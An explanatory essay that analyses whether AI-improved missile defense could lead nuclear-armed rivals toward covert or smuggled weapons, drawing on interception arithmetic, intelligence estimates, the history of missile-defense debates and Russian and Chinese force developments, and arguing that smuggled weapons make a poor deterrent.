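# Covert nuclear delivery and attribution if AI makes missile defense effective

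## What missile defense would change, and what covert delivery means

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading a rival from attacking by making the likely penalty outweigh anything it could win. Between nuclear-armed states, that penalty is a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has suffered a nuclear attack. Most of the weapons used to retaliate would travel on missiles, so a working missile defense (the sensors, interceptors and command systems meant to destroy missiles or warheads before they land) would weaken the threat. No country has a missile defense that could stop a large attack. Analysts disagree about whether artificial intelligence could make one possible, and about how a nuclear-armed rival would respond. One possibility is covert delivery, in which the rival avoids the interceptors by smuggling a weapon into the country.

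### How a second strike deters

In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara described American strategy as keeping a "highly reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage" on any aggressor, even after a surprise first strike. This requires that enough nuclear weapons survive the attack and then reach their targets.

States have put enormous effort into trying to ensure that some of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described these states' methods on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The United States spreads its weapons across underground silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. In each case an attacker must expect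 to miss some weapons, and a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

This kind of deterrence limits peacetime bargaining as well as war. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over Moscow on matters Russia cares about deeply, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. He followed the theorists Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis in calling this a balance of nerves, where resolve matters more than the size of an economy or an arsenal. If one side could withstand retaliation, the balance of power would matter again.

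Lalwani listed three ways to reach that position. A state could destroy all of a rival's weapons in a first strike, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or intercept the missiles launched in reply. AI might help with each. For the first, the Modern War Institute at West Point expects advanced AI to speed up the old contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them, helping both sides. The three methods also reinforce one another, since a missile defense has to intercept only the missiles that survive a first strike.

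### What interception does to the numbers

Suppose a state can still launch 300 warheads after an attack. A defense that intercepts 90% of them lets 30 through, and one that intercepts 99% lets 3 through. Raising the interception rate from 90% to 99% therefore cuts the number that get through by nine-tenths. These figures are illustrative, and no existing system comes near these interception rates.

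They also show how hard it is to stop every warhead. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Dean Wilkening, 1999) uses a simple rule. If the defense destroys each warhead with probability K, independently of the others, the chance that none of W warheads gets through is K^W. The rule gives these results for attacks of three sizes.

| Warheads launched | Average number through at 90% | Average number through at 99% | Chance that none gets through at 90% | Chance that none gets through at 99% |
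|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 3 | practically nil | 5% |
| 30 | 3 | 0.3 | 4% | 74% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 35% | 90% |

Whether three warheads are enough to deter is a matter of judgment. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. Hardly any political aim is worth three such strikes, and on this view a shield that stops 99% of a large attack still leaves its owner deterred. But the defended state's leaders may come to believe that fewer warheads than average will get through, or that the rival will back down first because it knows how few would land. The rival, meanwhile, can no longer be confident of hitting any particular target. A 99% shield weakens deterrence without ending it, and how much it does so depends on what each government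 thinks the other will risk.

The physicists noted that a defense against nuclear missiles protects decisively only once it is nearly perfect, but affects strategy and the arms race at once. Major weapons take a decade or more to develop and should then remain useful for another decade, so planners have to guess at a rival's defenses 20 years ahead, and they tend to assume the worst. In the 1960s, McNamara argued in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that an American missile defense would force the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive forces, leaving the United States no safer.

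### Why small arsenals lose their deterrent first

A state that wants three warheads to land needs 30 surviving warheads against a 90% shield and 300 against a 99% shield. For Russia, 300 is a small share of the stockpile, but smaller nuclear powers would find that number difficult or impossible to reach. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), China has around 620 warheads and North Korea around 60, while Russia and the United States together hold about 83% of the world's usable warheads. Three hundred surviving warheads would be nearly half of China's arsenal and five times North Korea's.

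Stockpile totals also overstate the strength of the smaller nuclear powers, because many of their warheads would not be ready to use. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated in *World nuclear forces* that China had perhaps up to 34 warheads deployed with its forces in January 2026 and kept the great majority in storage. If China were attacked by surprise, most of its warheads would not be on launchers.

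*Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulates an American first strike on China in the 2030s, starting from a 2020 model by the scholar Wu Riqiang. Even when the Chinese force is considerably larger and on high alert, at most 22 mobile launchers survive in the simulation, carrying fewer than 30 working warheads. Advocates of better American defenses already think future systems should be able to stop an attack of that size. By the table above, a 90% shield would let through about three of 30 warheads, and a 99% shield would most likely let through none.

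The result rests on assumptions that favor the attacker. China might launch its silo missiles on warning, before the American warheads arrived. According to the analysis, trying to exploit the advantage would also be dangerous, partly because it would use up too many of the weapons the United States needs to deter Russia. Still, the estimate explains why the same missile defense could look like a nuisance to Russia and a threat to survival to China or North Korea. According to the Georgetown Security Studies Review, if China wants only a minimum deterrent, even an American ability to intercept a small part of it could lead China to build more than it now intends.

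### Why interceptions are not independent

The table treats interceptions as independent of one another. Real interceptions depend on the same radars, software, designs and assumptions about what the enemy's warheads look like, so they can fail together.

Wilkening's model includes part of this by splitting the chance of destroying a warhead into two factors: the chance that the defense detects, tracks and correctly identifies it, and the chance that at least one interceptor then hits it. Firing more interceptors raises only the second. Suppose the defense tracks and identifies 99% of warheads, and each shot at a tracked warhead succeeds 70% of the time. Four shots destroy a warhead with a probability of about 98%. More shots can't raise that above 99%, because the defense doesn't fire at a warhead it has mistaken for a decoy. Wilkening found that, with this limit, no number of interceptors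 gives an 80% chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of more than 22.

In theory, separate layers of defense can stop more warheads than one layer alone. Two layers that each stop 97% of warheads would together stop about 99.9%, enough to block all of 100 warheads with a probability of 0.9. That holds only if the layers have no weakness in common, and Wilkening noted that there are few ways to test this under realistic wartime conditions. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's badly built missiles shed fragments and swerved by accident, and the Patriot interceptors fired at them apparently succeeded with between 9% and 25% of shots, possibly fewer. The failures had the same cause each time, so a second shot did not have an independent chance of success.

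Failures that affect every interception in an attack would matter even more for deterrence. Suppose two shields each face 300 warheads and stop 99% of them on average, letting three through. With the first, each interception succeeds or fails independently, so nearly always fewer than ten warheads get through. The second stops every warhead 99 times in 100 and fails completely the other time, letting all 300 through. A leader who strikes first behind the second shield accepts a 1-in-100 chance of losing the country, and nobody could be sure before a war which kind of shield they had. AI might make this problem worse, because software that had learned to identify a rival's decoys incorrectly would repeat its mistake on every shot.

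Uncertainty about whether a missile defense works should make the defended state slower to attack. Its rival cannot inspect the defense, so it must plan for the possibility that the system works. The rival can therefore have a motive to get around the defense even if the defense would have failed.

### Ways around the shield, and their names

Wilkening used "circumvention" to mean getting around missile defenses by any means of delivery other than a ballistic missile. This includes cruise missiles, which fly low through the air under power. Some newer weapons of this kind exist or are in development. *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition* (Facini and Stewart, 2025) described President Putin's announcement that Russia had successfully tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a display of weapons built to get around American defenses.

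Non-missile delivery is a narrower category that covers any way of bringing a nuclear weapon to its target other than by missile, whether the state fields the weapon openly or keeps it secret. Examples include a bomb dropped from an aircraft and Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, which would reach a coast without crossing an interceptor's path. Both belong to a declared military force, and a rival can watch for them as it watches for submarines.

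Covert delivery is non-missile delivery that depends on secrecy, such as smuggling. Pre-positioning means placing a weapon in or near a rival's territory before any conflict begins. The two often go together, but a state could also try to smuggle a weapon in after a war had started, when the rival would be looking much harder. Winter-Levy raised both possibilities in the 80,000 Hours interview and compared them to Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian air bases, which used drones that Ukrainian agents had smuggled deep into Russia. According to CSIS, that operation took 18 months to plan. It shows that a state can place conventional weapons inside a nuclear power undetected, but it is thin evidence about nuclear weapons. The drones had to stay hidden only until a date that Ukraine chose, while a nuclear deterrent would have to stay hidden and working for as long as the rivalry lasted.

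Attribution is the judgment of who was responsible for an attack, based on technical, intelligence and police evidence. The launch of a long-range missile largely establishes who is responsible. Satellites and radars can detect a North Korean launch within a minute, and the warhead then needs about 40 minutes to reach Boston. A smuggled weapon gives no such warning, and investigators would have to work backwards from the explosion to identify the attacker.

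### Three uses of a hidden weapon

A hidden nuclear weapon could serve its owner in three different ways, and arguments about covert delivery often go wrong by failing to distinguish them.

A state could keep a covert weapon as a secret reserve, to be used only if an enemy attacks and the state's own missiles fail to get through. Such a reserve could be used for revenge, but it cannot deter a rival who has no idea that it exists. At most, the rival might suspect that it exists. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand, a system designed to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the national leadership, likewise deters an enemy only as far as the enemy believes in it. Tracing the weapon to its owner hardly matters in this case, because by the time the owner used it, a nuclear war would be under way and the rival would know whom it was fighting.

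A state could instead declare that the weapon exists and hide only its location, as states do with ballistic missile submarines. Britain's letters of last resort, the prime minister's sealed orders to submarine commanders in case an attack destroys the country, are similar in that the public knows they exist but not what they say. A declared weapon can deter if the rival believes the declaration and cannot find the weapon. Being traced does not harm the owner, which has already identified itself and wants the rival to remember who it is.

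In an anonymous attack, the owner sets off the weapon without claiming it and hopes that the victim cannot tell whom to punish. Of the three uses, this is the only one that depends on not being traced. It deters nobody, because a threat works only if the target knows who is making it. The attacker is instead trying to escape deterrence. A state whose missiles cannot get through the victim's defenses has more reason to hide its role, but it also has more to lose if it is traced, because the victim could retaliate with little fear of a counterstrike.

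A government that found a foreign nuclear weapon on its soil would have trouble telling whether the owner was holding it in reserve for retaliation or preparing to attack.

### The separate questions

Whether effective missile defense would lead to smuggled nuclear weapons depends on several questions, each with a different kind of evidence. One is whether missile defense will become effective at all. Pimpale (2026) argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undo the mutual vulnerability that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Whether interceptors could contribute to that is an engineering question, and the United States has already made building a missile shield national policy with Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in 2025.

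Rivals could respond to missile defense by building more missiles, adding decoys, or fielding weapons like Poseidon instead of smuggling in a nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy said only that states "may still have options" even against a perfect defense, not that they would choose smuggling. A state could also smuggle a weapon for reasons unrelated to missile defense, so the danger would remain even if the defense worked poorly.

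The risk that searchers find the weapon matters for all three uses, but it matters more for a deterrent force, which must avoid discovery every day, than for an attacker, who must avoid it once. The risk that investigators trace the weapon afterwards matters mainly for the anonymous attack. They would try to trace it through intelligence, police work and nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material or explosion debris to learn what it was and where it came from.

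If governments believed during a crisis that hidden nuclear weapons might be in place, they would have to act on rumors and partial findings, possibly with an enemy's missiles on alert, and a false report of a hidden weapon could be as dangerous as a true one.

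## The view that effective missile defense would push rivals toward smuggled weapons

People who expect missile defense to lead to smuggling argue that states would substitute one means of delivery for another. A nuclear-armed state wants to be able to retaliate whether or not its rival has a missile shield. The shield makes missiles less useful for retaliation but doesn't affect other means of delivery. Once its missiles can't get through, the state therefore has a reason to consider smuggling that it didn't have before.

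Rivals would have a strong motive to smuggle weapons. Pimpale wrote that a state without the means to retaliate would be "at the mercy of the aggressor" after a first strike. Even without a strike, its leaders would expect threats and demands that they could no longer answer with a threat of their own.

### Why the pull grows as the shield improves

Suppose a state expects 30 of its warheads to survive a first strike. Suppose it could also hide one weapon in its rival's territory, with a 30% chance that the weapon would stay undiscovered and work when needed. The 30% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure.

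With no missile defense, all 30 warheads land, and the hidden weapon adds an average of 0.3, or 1%. If a defense stops 90% of warheads, three land and the hidden weapon adds 10%. If it stops 99%, an average of 0.3 warheads land, so the hidden weapon contributes as much as the whole missile force.

A larger arsenal weakens the effect. A state with 300 surviving warheads would still expect three to land through a 99% shield, and the hidden weapon would again add only 10%. The argument is therefore strongest for a small nuclear power facing a very good defense. It also leaves out the risk that the target state finds the weapon, which could provoke the attack the weapon was meant to deter.

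### The argument in the debate about AI

Winter-Levy and Lalwani approached the subject through their *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. In their 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they argued that rivals would answer each advance in AI with countermeasures, many of them cheap and low-tech. For example, China could hang netting over roads to make its mobile launchers harder to find. Winter-Levy discussed decoys, large salvos and launches from unexpected directions before smuggling, which he grouped with undersea vehicles among the "more creative delivery methods" that would remain even if a defense could stop every missile.

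Both saw this as a reason to expect deterrence to survive, but they expected efforts to protect the ability to retaliate to be expensive, deepen distrust and make accidents more likely.

Winter-Levy's remark about smuggling applies to a world with perfect missile defense, which he called "unlikely". He cited talk of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

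He also argued that a government might not notice that its rival had begun using AI to get more out of intelligence it already collected, but could hardly miss the construction of a huge missile defense. A government that saw the defense being built would have years to add missiles or field other weapons before it needed to consider smuggling.

Very rapid progress in AI would shorten that time, and both urged governments to take the possibility seriously even if they thought it improbable. It is less clear that haste would favor smuggling, because smuggling also takes time to prepare, as Ukraine's drone raid did.

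*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is an online essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Its author expects nuclear weapons mainly to buy time for states that can develop their own AI, and expects states that can't to lose their independence eventually. But the essay also describes three problems for any defense. First, keeping up with a large arsenal is expensive. Second, construction is slow. Even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome was three years, long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the project. Third, even if every long-range missile could be stopped, a rival could still use torpedoes, stealth bombers or a smuggled weapon, and building more interceptors would not prevent that.

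The author concedes that a defense used alongside a first strike would have to stop only the missiles that survived the strike, and thinks this combination could plausibly succeed. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm, while China could probably protect its deterrent because it has its own AI industry.

This concession supports a stronger argument for smuggling than the essay makes. A first strike could also destroy bombers on their airfields and torpedoes in port, so fielding those weapons openly would not by itself restore a state's ability to retaliate. A weapon already hidden abroad would escape both the first strike and the interceptors if the attacker did not know where it was.

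### From Star Wars to "rogue states"

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program meant to produce a defense against a large nuclear attack. In Time's *Reagan for the Defense*, a Stanford physicist predicted that the Russians would try to negate whatever the United States built. Kosta Tsipis of MIT said that such a defense would be useless unless it was perfect. The Soviet Union had about 8,500 warheads, so if it had launched them all, a defense that stopped 90% would have let about 850 through.

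Critics also pointed out that the program would not stop bombers or low-flying cruise missiles. This was already an argument that rivals would switch to other weapons, but the Soviet Union fielded these weapons openly and in large numbers. A country with thousands of warheads and a bomber force had little need to smuggle weapons. Supporters thought Soviet leaders would instead become more willing to give up their missiles once they realized the missiles were obsolete.

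Smuggling became more central to the debate when the expected adversary was a smaller power. In 1968, American intelligence analysts had considered whether China, which then had no missile that could reach the United States, might smuggle in a bomb. After the Cold War, the same question came up about North Korea, Iran and Iraq. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, described how the case for missile defense had shifted from countering the huge Soviet force to countering the few missiles that such "rogue states" might build.

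*America's Achilles' Heel* (1998), by Falkenrath, Newman and Thayer, examines covert attack by states and terrorists using nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the book, most analysts assumed that the main danger was states using such weapons in war with ordinary military means, and had "imprudently neglected" covert attack. Falkenrath and his colleagues thought that more states and groups were gaining access to the weapons and that restraints on using them were eroding. Their argument does not depend on missile defense, which would at most add a motive for covert attack.

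### The estimates of 1999 and 2001

The US government made its own comparison of missile and non-missile delivery in two National Intelligence Estimates, which are joint judgments by the country's intelligence agencies. The public summary of the first, *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), lists six advantages of non-missile delivery and suggests that it "might be the means of choice for terrorists". The summary does not state whether a missile or non-missile attack was more likely.

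A few months later, Robert Walpole, the intelligence officer responsible for the estimate, said in his *Statement for the Record to the Senate Subcommittee on International Security* (2000) that an attack on US territory with weapons of mass destruction would probably come by non-missile means, "most likely from non-state entities". The agencies adopted this judgment in their next estimate, completed in December 2001. Its public summary, the US Intelligence Community's *Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat Through 2015* (2002), lists the same six advantages of non-missile delivery. By then, the attacks of September 11 had led the agencies to spend far more effort on terrorism.

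This judgment is easy to overinterpret. It ranks one danger above another without giving a probability for either, and it covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Of terrorist attacks with these weapons, the analysts in 1999 described only those using chemical agents or toxic industrial chemicals as increasingly likely.

The six advantages also look different for a nuclear power whose own tested missiles can no longer get through.

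| Advantage of non-missile delivery in the estimates | Does it apply to an established nuclear power facing an effective shield? |
|---|---|
| It costs less than developing long-range missiles | Partly: the state has already paid for its missiles, but it would have to pay for more |
| The attacker can act covertly and hide its role to escape retaliation | Only for an anonymous attack, since a state that wants to deter has to be known |
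| It is more reliable than missiles that have not been fully tested | Hardly for Russia or China, more so for a newer missile power |
| It is more accurate than a new state's first long-range missiles | Hardly for Russia or China, more so for a newer missile power |
| It spreads biological agents more effectively | No |
| It avoids missile defenses | Yes |

Most of the advantages come from the shortcomings of new missile programs and would fade as those programs matured. Walpole made the same point in testimony quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Threats Continue, Administration Officials Says*. Only the last item on the 1999 list is the substitution argument, and it was a single line. The agencies did not claim that missile defense would make smuggling more common.

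### From "could" to "would"

In 1999 the US Intelligence Community expected countries with missile programs to respond to missile defense with larger forces, decoys and other countermeasures. Glaser and Fetter expected China, which then had about 20 single-warhead missiles able to reach the United States, to build more, and they advised American leaders to accept this as a reasonable response. China's arsenal has since grown to around 620 warheads, which fits the prediction, though American missile defense is only one possible reason for the growth.

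At a March 2002 hearing, printed in the U.S. Senate's *CIA National Intelligence Estimate of Foreign Missile Developments* (2003), Senator Thad Cochran asked Walpole why countries kept spending on long-range missiles if other ways of delivering a weapon were easier and cheaper. Walpole answered that missiles brought prestige, deterrence and the power to coerce, while the alternatives were "primarily terrorist-type weapons". He noted that North Korea had gained a great deal of influence from one failed launch and one missile that it had never flown.

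Cochran then asked whether North Korea could have gained as much from a nuclear weapon that it delivered some other way. Walpole replied that it could have, but only if it let the world know about the weapon and kept it safe from an American attack. "If you do not know about it, you cannot feel threatened by it," he said.

This is the best official evidence on what states would choose, but it comes from a time without an effective shield. North Korea's missiles brought it influence because Americans thought that one might get through. If a shield could reliably stop them, they would lose much of the advantage that Walpole described, and a hidden weapon would look less inferior. States' choices in 2002 are therefore weak evidence of what they would choose against a defense that worked. The agencies might also have missed a smuggling program. Walpole told the senators that a missile program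 was "by far" easier to follow than work on a portable weapon, so a lack of evidence of smuggling means less than a lack of evidence of a missile program would.

There are also reasons to distrust arguments based on what a state could do. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld forecast a much more alarming missile threat than earlier intelligence estimates had. According to Glaser and Fetter, this was partly because the commission put more weight on what countries could build than on what they were likely to build. Intelligence agencies then began publishing both kinds of forecast, but some of their analysts still complained that the "could" forecasts got too much prominence. Even forecasts of what was likely could be too high. In 1999 the agencies thought the United States would probably face long-range missiles from Iran within 15 years, and possibly from Iraq, but neither country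 had tested one by 2015.

Effective missile defense would push a rival toward smuggled weapons only if several other conditions held. Adding missiles and decoys would have to be ineffective or too expensive. Weapons that the state could field openly, such as Russia's Poseidon torpedo, would have to be unavailable or too easy to destroy in a first strike. Its leaders would also have to reject bargaining away weapons that had lost their value, as Reagan's supporters hoped would happen, and believe that a hidden weapon was worth the risk of discovery.

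Russia and China have so many other options that they would probably not get past the first two conditions. A small nuclear power could get past them much sooner, especially if the shield went up quickly. But it would also have more to fear from discovery than Russia or China would, because its missiles would be blocked.

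## The view that smuggled weapons make a poor deterrent

A smuggled bomb might reach its target when no missile could and still fail to deter anyone. A weapon has to meet four requirements to deter. The rival has to know it exists. The rival has to believe that it works and that its owner would use it. The owner needs firm control, so that the weapon goes off when the owner's leaders order it and at no other time. All of this has to last as long as the rivalry does, which may be decades. Secrecy makes the first two requirements harder to meet, and distance from home the last two.

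### Why secrecy undermines the threat

Walpole told senators in 2002 that nobody can feel threatened by a weapon they don't know about. Ballistic missile submarines avoid this problem because their owners hide only their locations. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues counted 13 such submarines in the Russian navy, each with up to 16 missiles (*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*). In October 2025 one of them fired a missile in an annual exercise that the Kremlin publicized. Foreign governments therefore have good evidence that the submarines exist and that their missiles fly, but this evidence doesn't help anyone find a submarine on patrol.

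Anything that proved a smuggled weapon was in place would also help the rival look for it, so the owner's safest announcement is a claim without evidence. A government with no hidden weapon could make the same claim just as easily, and the rival would have trouble telling whether the claim was true.

One answer is that deterrence doesn't need certainty. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rival sees a 10% chance that the claim is true and a 30% chance that the weapon, if it exists, would work when needed. It then faces a 3% chance of losing a city. That risk might well deter a cautious government from a war it didn't need to fight, but probably not from one it thought necessary. In either case, the government would start searching for the weapon.

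### Why distance undermines control

Governments keep a tight hold on nuclear weapons even on their own soil. China keeps most of its warheads in storage. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) thought President Xi Jinping's purge of military officials, including leaders of the missile force, made it unlikely that he would hand warheads to the military in normal times. In Russia, analysts believe that only President Putin and two others have the briefcases used to authorize a nuclear launch, and that one of those two must countersign his order. Russia also appears to keep the warheads for its shorter-range weapons in central depots.

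Russia seems to think it needs a guarded depot and specialist staff before it can station warheads abroad, even in neighboring Belarus, a willing ally. Kristensen and colleagues found that a Cold War depot there has gained four layers of security fencing, a guarded entrance, air defense positions and a rail line since 2023. New apartment blocks nearby would probably house staff from the Russian department that looks after nuclear weapons. President Lukashenko said in December 2024 that Belarus was hosting dozens of Russian warheads, but as of March 2026 there was no conclusive public evidence that any had arrived.

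A weapon hidden in a hostile country would have none of this protection. The few people guarding it could start a nuclear war, and their government could do little to supervise them. They could be arrested, change sides or misread a crisis. The government would also need a reliable way to give the order, possibly after a first strike had destroyed its command posts. If it gave its agents authority in advance, it would no longer control when the weapon was used.

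These problems grow with time. Submarines come home for repairs while others stay at sea, and Kristensen and his colleagues assume that at least one of each Russian class is out of service at any moment. A hidden weapon isn't rotated this way. If the owner's leaders leave it alone, they slowly lose confidence that it would work, and if they send people to check on it, they raise the risk of discovery.

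Even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose searchers have a 1% chance each year of finding any given weapon.

| Weapons hidden | Chance that searchers find at least one in 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 26% | 60% |
| 10 | 63% | 95% |

The 1% is an illustrative guess. An owner who hides more weapons, to be surer that one will work, also becomes more likely to be caught. The table understates this risk because it treats each search as separate, when the first discovery would set off a hunt for the rest. A navy that detects a submarine learns where one vessel is for a few hours, but a government that digs up a nuclear weapon has captured it, has proof of who put it there or can look for that proof, and may conclude that an attack is coming.

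### The three uses compared

A secret reserve, a declared weapon in a hidden place and an anonymous attack fail these requirements to different degrees.

| Use | Known to the rival | Believed | Under firm control | Lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret reserve | No | At most suspected | Hard, since the order must come after an attack or in advance | Must last for the whole rivalry |
| Declared weapon, hidden location | Yes | Doubtful, since a bluffer could say the same | Hard | Harder, since the announcement starts a search |
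| Anonymous attack | The attacker wants it unknown | Does not apply | Needed, but only briefly | Needed, but only briefly |

A declared weapon is the only one of the three that could deter, and it depends on a claim that the rival cannot check.

An anonymous attack isn't meant to deter anyone, so these failings are only weak evidence that no state would attack with a smuggled weapon. The main restraint on such an attack would have to be fear of being traced, and the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued that investigators probably would trace the weapon.

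### What Russia built to get past missile defenses

Russia has had a reason to look for ways around American interceptors since 2002, when the United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had kept American and Soviet defenses small. In March 2018 Putin presented six new weapons in his annual address and said the United States couldn't intercept them. According to *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026), he said they would restore the deterrent that the American withdrawal had weakened.

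Five of the six are missiles or ride on one: the heavy Sarmat missile, the Avangard glide vehicle, the Kinzhal and Zircon missiles, and the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik. The sixth, Poseidon, is a nuclear-powered torpedo. Russia did add a weapon that avoids interceptors altogether, as the substitution argument predicts, but it publicized that weapon on television.

Putin's explanation for the program deserves some doubt. *Long Shadows* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes decades of Russian efforts to build delivery systems that could defeat American defenses, with significant progress only in the last decade or so. The Soviets had the idea of a giant nuclear torpedo in the 1950s. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Putin's wonder weapons*, the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis was already writing about a Russian nuclear underwater drone in November 2015. Kristensen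 and colleagues also list parity with the United States, national prestige and weak conventional forces among Russia's motives for modernizing. But they think Russian leaders have long sincerely believed that American missile defense could one day threaten their ability to retaliate.

Burevestnik has done worse in testing. Cole cites a count of at least 13 tests since 2016 with only two partial successes, and an accident linked to the program killed at least five people in 2019. The missile apparently made its first successful long flight on October 21, 2025. Satellite images show a possible base with nine launch pads, but by March 2026 Russia had finished only four of the nine buildings that probably house the launchers. In August 2026 two aircraft that track missile tests arrived at an Arctic airfield, a possible sign of another test according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another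 test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

Russia tested Poseidon in late October 2025, a week after Burevestnik, and in early November Putin announced that both weapons were ready for deployment. Kristensen and colleagues did not believe that Poseidon was operational in March 2026. Petrov (2026), in *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*, reported for Russian state television that Putin described it in July as in its final stage and still moving toward combat duty. Its new carrier submarine, the Khabarovsk, began sea trials in August. Russian experts expect the first patrols before 2030, according to an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026). One of those experts said the torpedo could wait in the ocean until it received a signal. That would be the closest any declared weapon has come to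 pre-positioning, but it would wait at sea, and everyone would know it was Russia's.

Public testing also exposes failure. Satellite images suggested that Russia's Sarmat missile had failed four of five tests, one of which left a crater at the launch site. Russia announced a successful launch in May 2026, and images published in November suggest that the missile may be entering service. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov 2026) argued that such displays had revealed a growing gap between Russian propaganda and what the weapons could do, and had helped to weaken Moscow's nuclear threats. Foreigners who doubt publicly tested missiles would have more reason to doubt a smuggled weapon they have never seen.

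Putin seems to think the displays are worth the embarrassment. The share of modern weapons among Russia's missiles, submarines and bombers fell from 95% to 92% in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged that Putin cared much more about Poseidon, Burevestnik and the new medium-range Oreshnik missile.

One reported program breaks the pattern. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, and Cole reported in November 2026 that German intelligence thought Russia could put one in orbit within two months. The Kremlin denied it. Such a weapon would threaten the satellites that a missile defense relies on, so a state may well keep quiet about having one. Russia has, however, advertised the weapons it says it would use to retaliate.

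### More warheads

In *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) called adding warheads or missiles the simplest answer to a missile defense. Their list of likely responses also includes glide vehicles, weapons that go partly into orbit, countermeasures to help warheads get through, and cyber and anti-satellite weapons, but not smuggling.

Russia can now add warheads without breaking a treaty, because New START expired in February 2026. It was the last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules. Kristensen and colleagues estimated that Russia could raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60%. Loading the bombers would take hours or days, the submarines months, and the land-based missiles several years.

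By their figures, Russia appears to have about 420 stored warheads that would fit its long-range ballistic missiles. If it loaded all of them and all survived a first strike, a 90% shield would let through about 42 more warheads than before, and a 99% shield about four more. Even four is more than ten times the 0.3 of a warhead that the last section's hypothetical hidden weapon adds on average. Many of the missiles would not survive, but Russia would have to lose over nine-tenths of them before a hidden weapon did as well. Loading the extra warheads also involves no agents abroad.

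So far Russia has said it will keep to New START's limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year, but the United States turned the offer down, and one official called the treaty a "bad deal". Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). In November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security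 Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

China has been adding warheads for years. In 2020 the Pentagon put China's arsenal in the low 200s. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimated about 600, and a year later the estimate was about 620. The Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 by 2030, though it has stopped repeating an earlier forecast of 1,500 by 2035. Its forecasts call for caution, because in 1984 American defense intelligence thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and China still had nowhere near that many in 2020.

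Beijing has not announced this growth the way Putin announced his torpedo. It has never published the size of its arsenal and has barely acknowledged building three large fields of missile silos. But it dug the silos where commercial satellites could photograph them, and in September 2024 it notified the United States and France before test-launching a long-range missile. A rival has to know about a weapon to be deterred by it, but it doesn't matter much whether the rival learns from a speech or a photograph.

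### The threat to detonate a stockpile at home

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggested a declared threat that missile defense could not stop, because it requires no delivery. If a rival's artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, were about to make a weaker state's nuclear weapons useless, that state could threaten to set off a stockpile hidden in a remote location, possibly on its own territory. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would harm the rival wherever it was.

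The threat does well on three of the four requirements. The state would announce it, and the weapons could stay at home under the state's own guards for as long as it liked. The threat does worst on the fourth requirement, belief, for almost the opposite reason from a smuggled bomb. The rival would have little trouble believing that the stockpile existed, but it would also have to believe that leaders would carry out an act that killed their own people and those of countries with no part in the quarrel.

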